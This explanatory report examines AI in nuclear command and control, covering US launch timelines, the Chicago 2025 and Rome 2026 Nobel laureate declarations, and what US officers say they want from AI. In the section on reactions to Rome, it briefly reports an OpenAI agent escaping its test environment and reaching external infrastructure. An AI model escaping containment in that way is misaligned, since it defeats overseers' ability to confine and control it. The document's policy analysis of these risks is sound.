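# AI and nuclear weapons: what expert meetings have concluded, and the arguments for and against near-term integration

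## What is nuclear command and control, and what counts as bringing AI into it?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends orders to its forces. It is part of a larger nuclear enterprise that also includes warheads, missiles, submarines, bases, maintenance and planning. Since 2025, Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists and AI researchers have met to discuss the effects of bringing artificial intelligence into these systems. Many of the specialists say some integration is inevitable, and almost all of them oppose letting a machine decide to launch. Whether those two views conflict depends on which part of the system is being discussed and what counts as AI.

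Most of the public detail concerns the United States. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components: early-warning satellites and radars, command posts on the ground and in the air, and the phone lines, undersea cables, radios and satellite links that join them to missiles, submarines and bombers. Successive governments added these piece by piece from the 1950s on, without an overall design. Under what the Pentagon calls the "always/never" requirement, the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off by accident or without that order. These demands conflict because a change that allows a faster launch can also make a mistaken or unauthorized one more likely.

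*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Russia's system as vast and decades old, like the American one, and China's as simpler and free of Cold War hardware. India and Pakistan keep tighter central control with less infrastructure, which raises the worry that a single failure could disable the whole system.

### One attack, minute by minute

Suppose Russia fires land-based missiles at the United States. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Bruce Blair (2019), a former missile launch officer, reconstructs what would follow. By his account, an infrared satellite detects the hot plume of a rising missile within about a minute. It passes the data to warning teams at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and at Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces. Four minutes after launch,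 those teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear attack is coming.

At medium or high, officers alert the president and bring whichever advisers they can reach into a phone or video conference. That takes until about minute nine. The head of Strategic Command then has roughly one minute to describe the threat, explain the possible responses and their consequences, and recommend one. Between minutes 10 and 15, ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight, and the warning teams confirm the attack. The president deliberates meanwhile and has until about minute 17 to decide.

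The decision belongs to the president alone. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). A military aide carries the "football", a suitcase with communications equipment and a book of prepared war plans, and the president carries the "biscuit", a card with personal identification codes. In Blair's timetable, it takes about half a minute to name an option and read out the codes. The Pentagon's war room then writes an emergency action message, half the length of a tweet, with the launch time, the codes that unlock the weapons and the codes that prove the order genuine. The message goes out by minute 20. Missile crews check it against their own codes, set the targets and transmit the launch signal by minute 22, and the land-based missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes. Russian warheads begin to explode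 on US soil between minutes 27 and 30. American submarines start firing some minutes after that. None of the missiles can be recalled after launch.

Estimates differ on how long the president would have to decide. Blair's timetable allows seven minutes after the first briefing. The Congressional Research Service reports an estimate of less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, subtracts the time needed to establish that the attack is real, and is left with "at best 2-3 minutes". All three estimates assume a missile that takes half an hour to arrive from Russian territory. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in half that time, which in Blair's timetable is before the president has given any order. Public sources cannot settle the exact figure, but under all of these estimates, no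 one would have time to examine how software had reached its result.

### Two kinds of sensor

The wait for the radars follows from a rule called dual phenomenology, which requires at least two types of sensor that use different physics to detect an attack before a state responds. An infrared satellite detects heat, while a radar detects echoes. Sunlight glinting off high cloud may cause a false alarm on the satellite, but it produces no radar echo, so the two seldom give the same false alarm at once. The rule protects much less well against false data that enter the computers processing both sensors' signals.

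Accounts differ on when the dual phenomenology rule applies. Saltini and colleagues write that the US system issues an alert only after two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. In Blair's sequence, the president is already on the line when the radars first detect it. Most likely, satellite data alone can start the conference, and the radar data then affect how seriously everyone takes the warning. The Nautilus Institute's analysis of Strategic Command's instruction on missile warning describes dual phenomenology as a way to set the threat level of an event that satellites have detected.

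This order of events affects where AI could do harm. Software that judges satellite data would influence decisions in the first minutes, before a second sensor can contradict it. Software that merges satellite and radar data into one score might remove the independence between sensors that makes the rule useful. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* raises that worry about China, where it finds interest in merging data from different sensors and optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones.

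### Why the minutes matter

A president has to decide within the half hour only if the country plans to fire before the enemy's warheads land. This posture is called launch on warning, and US officials call their version launch under attack. It developed because land-based missiles sit in silos at known locations, where a first strike could destroy them. The National Security Archive (2019) published a Strategic Air Command history from 1968 that favoured firing on warning as an answer to Soviet submarine missiles, along with records from the Carter and Reagan years, when the option entered the US war plan.

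The president may decline this option. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, points out that a president can always wait and gather more information, though waiting may sometimes leave the country worse off. Critics want to abolish the option. They note that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait for better evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders reply that a president is unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed responses strengthens deterrence.

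The critics' best evidence is the submarine fleet. According to *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, most US nuclear weapons are on submarines at sea that an attacker cannot destroy in a first strike, so deterrence no longer needs a quick launch from silos. Those submarines give the United States a second-strike capability, which means it can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. *The Three-Body Problem* (Edelman, 2026) traces Cold War thinking about a stable balance to the idea that both sides needed forces of this sort. When both have them, neither gains much by striking first or by racing to build more weapons, a condition specialists call strategic stability.

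A defender of prompt launch might object that missiles surviving on submarines are useless unless someone also survives to order their use and the order gets through. Edelman, a former US under secretary of defense, worries chiefly about an attack on the leadership and its communications, a danger that the submarines do not address.

The consequences of a software error therefore depend on a country's nuclear posture. A false alarm could start a war if the country is ready to fire on warning, but would cause only a few frightening minutes if it plans to wait out an attack. Herbert Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that AI in nuclear command can't be judged separately from the forces it would serve. For example, he says a state that scrapped its silo-based missiles would reduce the danger from false indications of attack, because it would have no such missiles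 to launch in a hurry.

### Three kinds of software

People in this debate use "AI" for rule-based programs, for machine learning and for large language models. A rule-based program follows instructions that programmers wrote, such as issuing an alert if a heat reading or a trajectory passes a preset threshold. Much of NC3 already runs on automation of this general kind. Saltini and colleagues list software that assesses threats from sensor data, tracks the readiness of forces, presents options at command centres and composes the launch message once a human has decided. An engineer can, at least in principle, trace why a rule-based program gave a particular output.

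In machine learning, developers supply example data, and training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes machine learning software that the arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. To reduce false tracks, it uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. Lin stresses that everything an advanced model has learned is stored in a vast set of parameters, which people generally cannot translate into rules they understand. The method is also statistical, so a model may find that a signal resembles past launches without explaining what is causing it. Users can catch the model's errors only by comparing its outputs with some known truth. Missile tests provide data on real launches, but nobody has data from a real nuclear missile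 attack.

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are machine-learning models trained on enormous quantities of text that generate text in reply to a request. They can summarise intelligence reports or draft courses of action, which a missile-tracking program cannot. But they also take on the biases and gaps in their training text, and strategic advice is much harder to judge right or wrong than a missile track.

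Because of these differences, the claim that "AI is already in nuclear command" may be true of a system if AI includes automation in general, but may well be false of the same system if AI means a language model that advises the president. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that integration of cutting-edge AI has begun. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with US government nuclear laboratories to test their models, which tells us more about research than about warning centres. Lin is more cautious, saying that the public does not know how any particular state uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command.

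Claims about AI in NC3, including denials, mean little unless they specify the function and the kind of software. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, said on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the slogan "no AI in NC3" confuses the issue and is "profoundly wrong". He wants AI in warning and detection but not in the decision to use the weapons. Those functions are harder to separate than he suggests, because in Blair's timetable the warning teams' confidence report determines whether the president gets a call at all. But he is right that the slogan covers very different uses of AI.

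### From auto-complete to the launch decision

Lin arranges the possible uses along a range. At one end, officials use autocomplete to write reports, and nobody objects. At the other is the decision to launch, which nobody seriously proposes giving to a computer, though Perimeter, the Soviet system for ensuring retaliation if the leadership died, is a harder case. The uses worth debating fall in between. Predictive maintenance means replacing missile or aircraft parts just before they fail. In war planning, AI might find the best flight path for a cruise missile long before any conflict. Sensor fusion combines data from many sensors to detect an incoming attack. Option generation gives commanders possible courses of action as a war approaches or after it has begun.

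Lin proposes several criteria for sorting these applications. An application carries less risk if mistakes have minor consequences, if industry already does something similar, and if people have time to review the output and a clear truth to check it against. Risk is also lower if the rest of the system can work without the AI, and if some independent safeguard can limit the damage. The more of these criteria an application meets, the better the case for it, though Lin does not add them up into a score.

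Maintenance does well on nearly all of them, since a mechanic can inspect the part. Peacetime planning does well on time, because staff have plenty of it to check a route. Planning would do much worse if the same software chose targets during a war, and Saltini and colleagues expect AI to be used in roughly that way, to re-rank targets as new intelligence arrives. There is some ground truth for testing sensor fusion, but almost no time to review its output. Option generation does worst of the four because it depends on judging an adversary's intentions, which nobody can look up, and the president may have only minutes to assess the advice.

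Even a clerical error in sending an order can have serious consequences. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

In the table below, the minutes follow Blair's timetable, and the longer intervals are rough estimates.

| Function | What AI would do | How quickly an error could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | Complete words, help draft reports | Rarely matters; a reader can correct it |
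| Maintenance | Predict which parts are about to fail | Days to months |
| Peacetime war planning | Propose flight paths and plans | Months or years, though the error stays in the plan until someone finds it |
| Early warning | Combine sensor data, screen out false tracks | Within 4 minutes of a launch, when the first confidence report is due |
| Advice to the president | Propose responses, predict consequences | Within about 7 minutes of the briefing |
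| Sending the order | Format and route the message | 2 to 4 minutes, with no recall |
| Launch decision | Replace the president's judgement; no serious proposal | Within minutes, and irreversibly |

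## What did the expert meetings in Chicago and Rome conclude?

Nobel laureates have led two assemblies on nuclear war, one in Chicago in July 2025 and one in and near Rome in July 2026. In Chicago, participants treated AI as one danger among many. They asked states to discuss it and nuclear-armed states to keep meaningful human control over nuclear command. In Rome, AI was half the subject, and participants asked for an international treaty against its "reckless integration" into nuclear command, control and launch systems, without defining "reckless". The claim that integration is inevitable comes from a journalist's interviews with about a dozen people in Chicago, and neither declaration makes it.

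### Chicago, July 2025

Physics Today's *Nobel laureates issue declaration for the prevention of nuclear war* (2025) credits the idea to physics Nobel laureates Brian Schmidt and David Gross and to Daniel Holz, an astrophysicist at the University of Chicago. According to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), Schmidt and Gross were following up a declaration laureates made at Mainau, Germany, in 2024. The four hosts were Pugwash, which scientists founded to work against nuclear weapons; the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Doomsday Clock; the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory; and the Outrider Foundation.

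The meeting ran from 14 to 16 July and ended on the 80th anniversary of the first atomic test. UChicago News reports that most of it was held in private. Panels covered nuclear winter, missile defence, nuclear testing, deterrence doctrine, the psychology of decisions in a crisis, weapons in space and the role of AI in nuclear command. Some sessions were lessons for the laureates. In Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, the journalist Matthew Gault, who covered the assembly, describes one in which the nuclear specialist Jeffrey Lewis used the view from an eighth-floor window to explain which parts of the Chicago skyline a single bomb would destroy.

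This division of labour affects how much weight the declaration deserves. On its website, the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War calls the laureates "a stand-in for the world's collective conscience", and most of the knowledge of nuclear command came from the specialists beside them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) puts attendance at about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts. UChicago News attributes the appeal to 13 laureates and 40 experts, perhaps because it counted only those who signed at the time. More people signed later, and Physics Today counted 129 laureates and 44 nuclear experts by the time its October issue went to press. Most of those laureates can't have attended. Their signatures show wide moral support for the appeal but add little evidence about what AI does in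 a warning centre.

Sources disagree even about how many recommendations there were. Pugwash counts nine, UChicago News 13 and the assembly's own website 14. The text has no numbering, which probably explains the spread. It has nine paragraphs of recommendations, and the words "we call" or "we further call" introduce 14 separate requests within them. Three of those 14 requests concern AI, all in the same paragraph:

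- All states should hold more dialogue on the scientific, legal and military implications of AI and other emerging technologies.
- Nuclear-armed states should ensure "meaningful and enhanced human control and oversight" of nuclear command and control, and allow more time for judging whether information is reliable and whether force is wise.
- Nuclear-armed states should adopt a "two-person rule", so that at least two people take part in any decision to use nuclear force.

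The signatories cited the fallibility of AI to justify the human-control request, and the fallibility of humans to justify the two-person rule. The rule could mean a large change for the United States, because the president now decides alone. The size of the change depends on what the signatories meant by "involved". If the second person must agree, the president loses sole authority. If the second person only has to advise, the existing conference call with the head of Strategic Command might already comply.

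Most of the other requests concerned traditional arms control. The signatories wanted the United States and Russia to start negotiating a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces. They also wanted restraint on missile defence and a continued halt to nuclear tests. UChicago News reports that members favoured using AI and satellites to detect secret tests, but the adopted text contains no such request, so the idea presumably came up in discussion.

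### Rome, July 2026

Rzeczpospolita's *Czy AI doprowadzi do nowej Hiroszimy?* (2026), a Polish newspaper report, describes the second assembly as the initiative of James Muller, an 83-year-old retired cardiologist. Muller co-founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. He spent two years preparing the meeting and talked with representatives of the Vatican, the United States, Russia and the United Nations. *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026), on IPPNW's own Peace and Health Blog, names IPPNW and the Chicago assembly as joint initiators.

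The Vatican provided the venue, Borgo Laudato Si', in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo. The organisers presented the assembly as a response to *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) on AI and human dignity that Pope Leo XIV had published in May 2026. The Domus Communis Foundation served as their secretariat. Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration* (2026) identifies the foundation's president as Cardinal Silvano Tomasi, who had spoken at the public event in Chicago the year before. Pugwash, the Bulletin and the Existential Risk Laboratory took part again, according to Free Times' *Vatican Hosts Global Summit of Nobel Laureates, AI Experts and Former Leaders* (2026).

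More than 200 people came, a much more mixed group than in Chicago. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) lists former heads of state, 30 universities and research institutions, and 20 leading figures in AI, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also lists "30 Nobel Laureates and Nobel-laureate organizations". Other reports shorten this to 30 laureates, which overstates the number of individual prizewinners if the 30 includes organisations. Diaz-Maurin writes in *AI for peace* (2026) that "over a dozen" laureates signed on 16 July.

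The participants spent two days in expert panels and working groups. *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* (Australian National University, 2026) reports that Erskine, a professor of international relations, spoke on a panel about the morality of AI in war and joined closed-door deliberations on the draft. Her working group covered AI regulation, international law and the prospects for talks among the United States, Russia and China. On the third day the laureates who were present signed the declaration at Rome's city hall.

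Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* reports that participants repeatedly discussed how hard it is to define meaningful human control when AI is changing the information people rely on. IPS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (2026) reports that other speakers raised different concerns. Maria Ressa, the journalist and peace laureate, spoke about disinformation, and Muhammad Yunus, the economist and peace laureate, spoke about the concentration of wealth. Karen Hallberg, the physicist who leads Pugwash, came closest to the subject of nuclear command, warning against letting algorithms analyse satellite images, interpret military situations or contribute to decisions in that area.

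The participants' declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), is just as broad. Its preamble covers job losses, cyber attacks, information warfare and the concentration of computing power in a few countries and companies. Its six principles address the arms race, AI development, responsible AI use, governance, leadership and nuclear disarmament. Only a few sentences deal directly with AI in nuclear command, and nearly all of them are in the principle on responsible use.

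### The two declarations compared

| Issue | Chicago, 2025 | Rome, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Meaningful and enhanced" human control and oversight of nuclear command and control | No automated system should make the final decision to launch; a treaty should preserve "meaningful human control" |
| Decision time | More time to judge whether information is reliable and whether force is wise | More decision time, lower alert levels and a move away from launch on warning |
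| Two-person rule | At least two people involved in any decision to use nuclear force | No such request |
| Fail-safe reviews | No such request | Nuclear states must review their forces to make unauthorised control or manipulation by AI harder |
| Cyber operations | No such request | Prevent malicious use of AI against critical nuclear infrastructure, and prevent cyber operations against NC3 |
| Treaty on AI | None; more dialogue between states | A treaty prohibiting "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems |
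| Slowdown of frontier AI | No such request | Shared mechanisms, such as verification and evaluations, to enable a coordinated slowdown |

What the signatories asked governments to do about AI changed most between the two meetings. In Chicago they asked states to discuss AI and each nuclear-armed state to keep control of its own system, while in Rome they asked for a legal prohibition that would apply across borders. They also extended the request from nuclear command to the AI industry, saying that no organisation should start fully automated self-improvement of AI systems without a way to monitor and halt it.

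That last demand is conditional, and so is the call for a slowdown. Governments, companies and international organisations are asked to "enable" a coordinated slowdown by building the means to verify it, rather than to slow down immediately.

The Rome text is more useful than the Chicago text on decision time. The Chicago signatories wanted leaders to have longer to decide but didn't specify how they would get it. The Rome participants asked states to move away from launch on warning, the main source of the time pressure. This request may be the document's most effective measure for reducing harm from a software error, but it appears under nuclear disarmament, several paragraphs after the treaty on AI, so a reader who looks only at the AI clauses will miss it.

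Losing the two-person rule is a step back, because a ban on automated launch decisions doesn't protect against a president who acts rashly, or who believes a false report and has nobody with the standing to object. The fail-safe reviews partly make up for this, since a thorough review could examine how one mistaken person might cause a launch. But the request in Rome was for reviews of a narrower risk, "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI", which would not cover an authorised program that gives a wrong answer by mistake.

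### What would count as reckless?

The word "reckless" implies that some integration would be acceptable. The declaration's only other guidance is its stated purpose, that "meaningful human control is maintained", and the participants had found that phrase hard to define over the previous two days. Suppose a state uses machine learning to help tell missiles from other objects in satellite data, with officers checking the result. The text would allow one signatory to call this reckless because there is no time to check properly, and another to call it a sensible way to reduce false alarms. The text also names "command, control, and launch systems" but not early warning, so a government might argue that the treaty doesn't cover the satellites at all.

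Because the sentence is vague, two hundred people with little in common, some of them from AI companies, could endorse it. In a treaty, that vagueness would be a serious defect, since any government that already promises to keep a human in the loop could claim to comply without changing anything. Whether states could negotiate and verify a more precise commitment is a question for arms control.

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, made more exact proposals when he spoke on the opening day. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, described the human in the loop as necessary but "clearly insufficient". He wanted AI that assists early warning to stay physically disconnected from launch authority, so that no fault in it could start a launch. He also wanted to rule out AI-assisted software for choosing nuclear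 targets, both in peacetime war plans and during a nuclear conflict. Finally, he wanted nuclear-armed states to report regularly to an international group of experts on the AI tools they use in command and control. These proposals are specific enough to be drafted into a treaty, but the final declaration includes none of them.

Twenty specialists from computer science, physics, law, geopolitics and industry had also met in Rome on 13 July, the day before the assembly opened. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) summarises the range of their views and states that it is not a consensus statement. The specialists objected to relying on a human in the loop because AI might already have selected the information the person sees, framed the options or used up the time for thought. Someone who approves a recommendation at that point may have control in name only. They also doubted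 the promised gain in speed, because staff might spend the minutes saved checking the machine's output.

The Rome clause on the final launch decision is the least demanding part of the declaration, because no government is openly proposing to hand that decision to AI. The treaty clause extends to earlier stages, where software would shape what the president hears, but the participants left that part undefined.

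The workshop report also concludes that a single treaty or institution is unlikely to be enough to govern AI, a general-purpose technology developed mostly by private companies. It recommends layers of narrower rules, some binding and some voluntary. This is compatible with the declaration, since a treaty on nuclear command could be one of the layers. The report also supports agreeing on core norms before anyone has solved verification. But it suggests that some specialists expected less from a treaty than the declaration might imply.

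### Where the word "inevitable" comes from

Gault went to Chicago to ask nuclear specialists about AI and reported their answers in WIRED and in his newsletter. In the newsletter, he writes that "the dozen or so people" he spoke with told him that mixing AI with nuclear weapons was inevitable and probably already happening.

The interviewees were serious experts at a serious meeting, so their agreement carries some weight, but the sample is small. If the Bulletin's figures are right, Gault spoke to roughly one in seven of those attending. Gault, as the reporter, chose whom to ask, and there was no vote. The interviewees also did not have to agree on what "AI" meant or which part of the nuclear enterprise they were discussing. Gault notes that many of them were sure integration would happen but less sure what it would consist of. Someone who expects AI to schedule missile maintenance and someone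 who expects it to advise the president could both have said that integration was coming.

The Chicago assembly did not adopt the claim that integration is inevitable. Its declaration contains no prediction about whether states will integrate AI, and its requests for control and oversight would make sense either way. The Rome participants came closer to rejecting the claim when they urged governments and developers to act "while the choice remains ours". They were referring to AI competition in general, so the phrase isn't a considered judgement about nuclear command, but people who thought the matter was settled would be unlikely to have chosen it.

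Mallory Stewart was assistant secretary of state for arms control under President Biden and is now executive vice president of the Council on Strategic Risks, a research institute. Like many others at the meeting, she considered it settled that AI and nuclear weapons would be combined in some way. She warned that AI could end up making decisions, be open to cyberattack, or hallucinate, meaning that it presents false statements as true. But she told Gault that "to cut [AI] off entirely is also a problem." She favored building in as much risk reduction and resilience as possible, then continuing to reassess as the technology changes.

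Stewart argued for constant reassessment because, in her view, the underlying capacity of AI keeps evolving, whereas that of a nuclear weapon does not, even though weapons programmes change. A safeguard that works for today's model may therefore fail for its replacement. For this reason she thought proposals to regulate AI like nuclear weapons missed the point. She also worried that racing for advantage and moving away from regulation would make all these problems worse. So a person can accept that integration is coming and still want strict limits on it, though calling it "inevitable" tends to obscure this.

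### Earlier workshops

Specialists had been meeting on this subject for years before the laureates did. In 2017 RAND, an American research institute, brought together experts on AI and on nuclear security to consider the period up to 2040. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn reported the results in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). Some participants doubted that AI would become capable enough to affect nuclear strategy, some thought it could be extremely dangerous, and others worried mostly that an adversary would deceive or tamper with it. Geist and Lohn concluded that even modest technical progress could weaken strategic stability by 2040, partly because a state might fear for its retaliatory forces if it merely believed that an enemy's AI could find them. They also thought AI might help, for example by giving leaders better information.

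The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held regional workshops in 2018 and 2019, covering Europe and North America, East Asia, and South Asia. In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), Vincent Boulanin and colleagues also stressed the importance of what states believe about each other's AI. Their conclusions were more political than RAND's. They recommended greater awareness of the risks, more transparency between states, and agreement on concrete limits to AI in nuclear forces.

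RAND's workshops produced a forecast that showed where participants disagreed, while SIPRI's produced a programme for governments. The laureates' declarations are closer to SIPRI's work, and the Rome treaty is a bolder version of its "concrete limits". RAND also considered AI's possible benefits in nuclear command, but the Rome text does not. It praises AI for medicine, science and the environment, but does not address whether better software might prevent a false alarm.

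### Reactions to Rome

Nikita Gryazin, a fellow at the European Leadership Network, a security research group, published a detailed response, *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), eleven days after the signing. He welcomes the text as a useful starting point but argues that governments should not wait for its proposed treaty. He argues that negotiations would take years, while states could now adapt familiar tools such as hotlines, notice of military exercises and lower alert levels. His model is the Vienna Document, an agreement from the end of the Cold War under which European states exchange military information and give notice of large exercises. An equivalent for AI could begin with states voluntarily sharing their principles for human control and setting up a procedure for AI-related incidents.

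Gryazin likes the fail-safe reviews best. He wants states to repeat them as the technology changes, and to test whether someone could corrupt the data or outputs, whether responsibility is clear and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. He cites a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and reached external infrastructure. The incident shows that a developer's assurances about how a model will behave are a poor substitute for barriers that physically or technically confine it, though, as he says, it doesn't show that a language model could get into a nuclear command system.

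He also judges the Chicago declaration more specific about human control and decision time. That is fair for human control, given the two-person rule, but seems wrong for decision time, because the Rome participants named the changes in posture that would give leaders more time to decide.

IPPNW drew a more radical conclusion. Ruth Mitchell, who chairs its board, said that integration is well under way and "cannot be reversed", and that the world must therefore eliminate nuclear weapons. The declaration also calls for talks leading to elimination "within an agreed and time-bound framework", but it doesn't base this on the inevitability claim. Gryazin's objection applies to Mitchell's argument too, because abolition is at best distant, negotiations are blocked, and somebody has to manage the risk in the meantime.

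Within two weeks, people in the AI industry expressed support for a slower pace. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports that more than 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 29 July. They warned that they could be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to set the pace of AI development deliberately. Clarke calls the request vague. It resembles the Rome clause on enabling a slowdown, but she reports no direct link between the two and doesn't mention nuclear command when describing the request.

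Schmidt, who helped to start the Chicago assembly and signed in Rome, said that the Vatican had brought together a mix of people that arguably nobody else could have. According to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026), he also said that he might reach a million people himself, while the pope could reach two billion. Religion Watch leaves open whether the declaration will affect policy. The record since Chicago is discouraging. The Chicago signatories asked Washington and Moscow to immediately begin talks on a successor to New START, but by the time Kimball spoke at Castel Gandolfo a year later, the treaty had expired with nothing to replace it.

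## What do nuclear forces use AI for, and what is the case for using more of it soon?

Nobody outside government can list the AI systems in any country's nuclear forces. American officers have described the tools they want, and outside analysts identify one current use, defending nuclear networks against hackers. Public information about the other nuclear-armed states consists of little more than promises and suspicions. There is a good case for adopting more AI soon for maintenance and for detecting intruders. The possible benefit is larger in missile warning, but there is little public evidence that the software works.

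Claims about adoption range from an official's statement that a system is in service, to a statement that staff are developing one, to a journalist's inference from a contract. Most of the public record consists of plans and inferences because militaries disclose little about how they are integrating AI, which Pranay Vaddi, who oversaw arms control at the White House's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk is "obviously a well-kept secret".

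### What American officers have said

In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a military computing conference in Omaha that the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex situations in which leaders have little time (*2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, Cotton, 2024). Decision support tools summarise information, predict what an adversary will do or propose options to a person who decides. By "human-led" Cotton meant that AI could inform people faster but must never make the decision for them.

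Cotton was describing work in progress, and much of his speech was a complaint about data. Strategic Command's data came in incompatible formats, and staff still typed some information in by hand. New software took a long time to get "authority to operate", the security approval it needs before it can run on a military network. Cotton said the command had "a long way to go" before it could use all its sources properly. With those problems in late 2024, the command was probably not close to putting a sophisticated model in front of the president, though two years have passed since then.

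Cotton also asked for research into the "cascading effects of AI models" and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". A cascade can occur when one model's output becomes another's input, so that an early error carries through to later models. Indirect integration is harder to detect. For example, an intelligence agency might use AI to summarise intercepted messages, then send the summary to a nuclear warning centre that has no AI of its own. The government could truthfully deny that it has AI in nuclear command even though its leaders would be relying on an AI-generated summary that may leave out some of what was intercepted.

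A month later, Cotton gave an example of what he wanted at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes his remarks. Cotton said he would rather take a couple of minutes than a couple of hours to return with options if a president asked how to carry out some action. He wanted AI to help with intelligence products and tracking the status of his own forces, and he denied having or wanting anything like the war-planning computer in the film *WarGames*.

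Other officers suggested more uses at an Air & Space Forces Association symposium in 2025. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested that AI could study past faults in NC3 equipment and predict when it will need maintenance. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, wanted AI to choose the fastest and safest path for a message from the president to the forces. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara assured the audience that the president would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

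Neuman's proposal is the most worrying of these because the message might be a launch order. He argued that a human operator could not tell which of the many paths an enemy had compromised, so AI would have to. He also argued that a human must stay in the loop because corrupted data could spoil the AI's output in ways no one could detect. Each point is reasonable on its own, but together they leave it unclear what the human would check, since the operator would be reviewing a choice that Neuman says operators cannot make.

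### How far has the United States got?

Admiral Richard Correll, who now heads Strategic Command, told its 2026 Deterrence Symposium that the United States was going through a "once-in-every-other-generation" modernisation. According to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*, he said the Pentagon was simultaneously replacing its bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, modernising NC3 and integrating AI. He listed AI and NC3 separately, so his remarks are not evidence that AI has entered the command system.

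In June 2026, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, and Michael Depp judged that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Defense Department for now. War on the Rocks had asked them to revisit an article they had written on AI and nuclear stability. The department is concentrating on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work, and has used it for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran. They added that work on AI for nuclear operations has not stopped, and gave the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as an example.

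Scharre and Depp's example is the closest thing to a documented current use. It goes slightly further than Lin, who knew of no specific use that any country had made public. But they name only a field of work, without identifying a product or command post, and people without access to classified programmes could easily miss other uses.

Some journalists think adoption is moving faster. In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), Keating, a Vox correspondent who spent months reporting on the subject, describes an "increasing encroachment" of AI into threat identification and decision support. Several former heads of Strategic Command told him firmly that they wanted a human in the loop. Keating also says that a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic was reportedly partly about whether the military could use Anthropic's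 models to defend against an incoming missile attack. If so, somebody at the Pentagon wanted to keep that option open, but this doesn't show that anybody had built such a system.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* goes further and says that the AI used in Iran "is now coming to the nuclear arsenal". It cites a $200 million Air Force contract with Rhombus Power for software to support strategic decisions, and a trade-press report that the company tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government. Software that forecasts a launch could influence a nuclear crisis, but neither the contract nor the tracking shows that Rhombus's software is connected to the system that warns the president or sends orders.

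Scharre and Depp's account seems more likely. It fits Cotton's troubles with data and Vaddi's recollection that people in nuclear policy asked why they should take on AI when they already had delayed weapons programmes and hostile rivals to think about. The situation could change quickly, because the Pentagon is gaining experience with similar software in conventional war and could move it to nuclear forces.

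### What about the other nuclear-armed states?

The most direct official claim about China and Russia comes from Cotton, who told reporters in August 2024 that the United States bars AI from authorising nuclear operations and that China and Russia may not do the same, according to The Washington Times (2024). He was voicing a suspicion, and he spoke as the commander of a rival force. Three months later, Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Taken at face value, that statement partly answers the suspicion about China.

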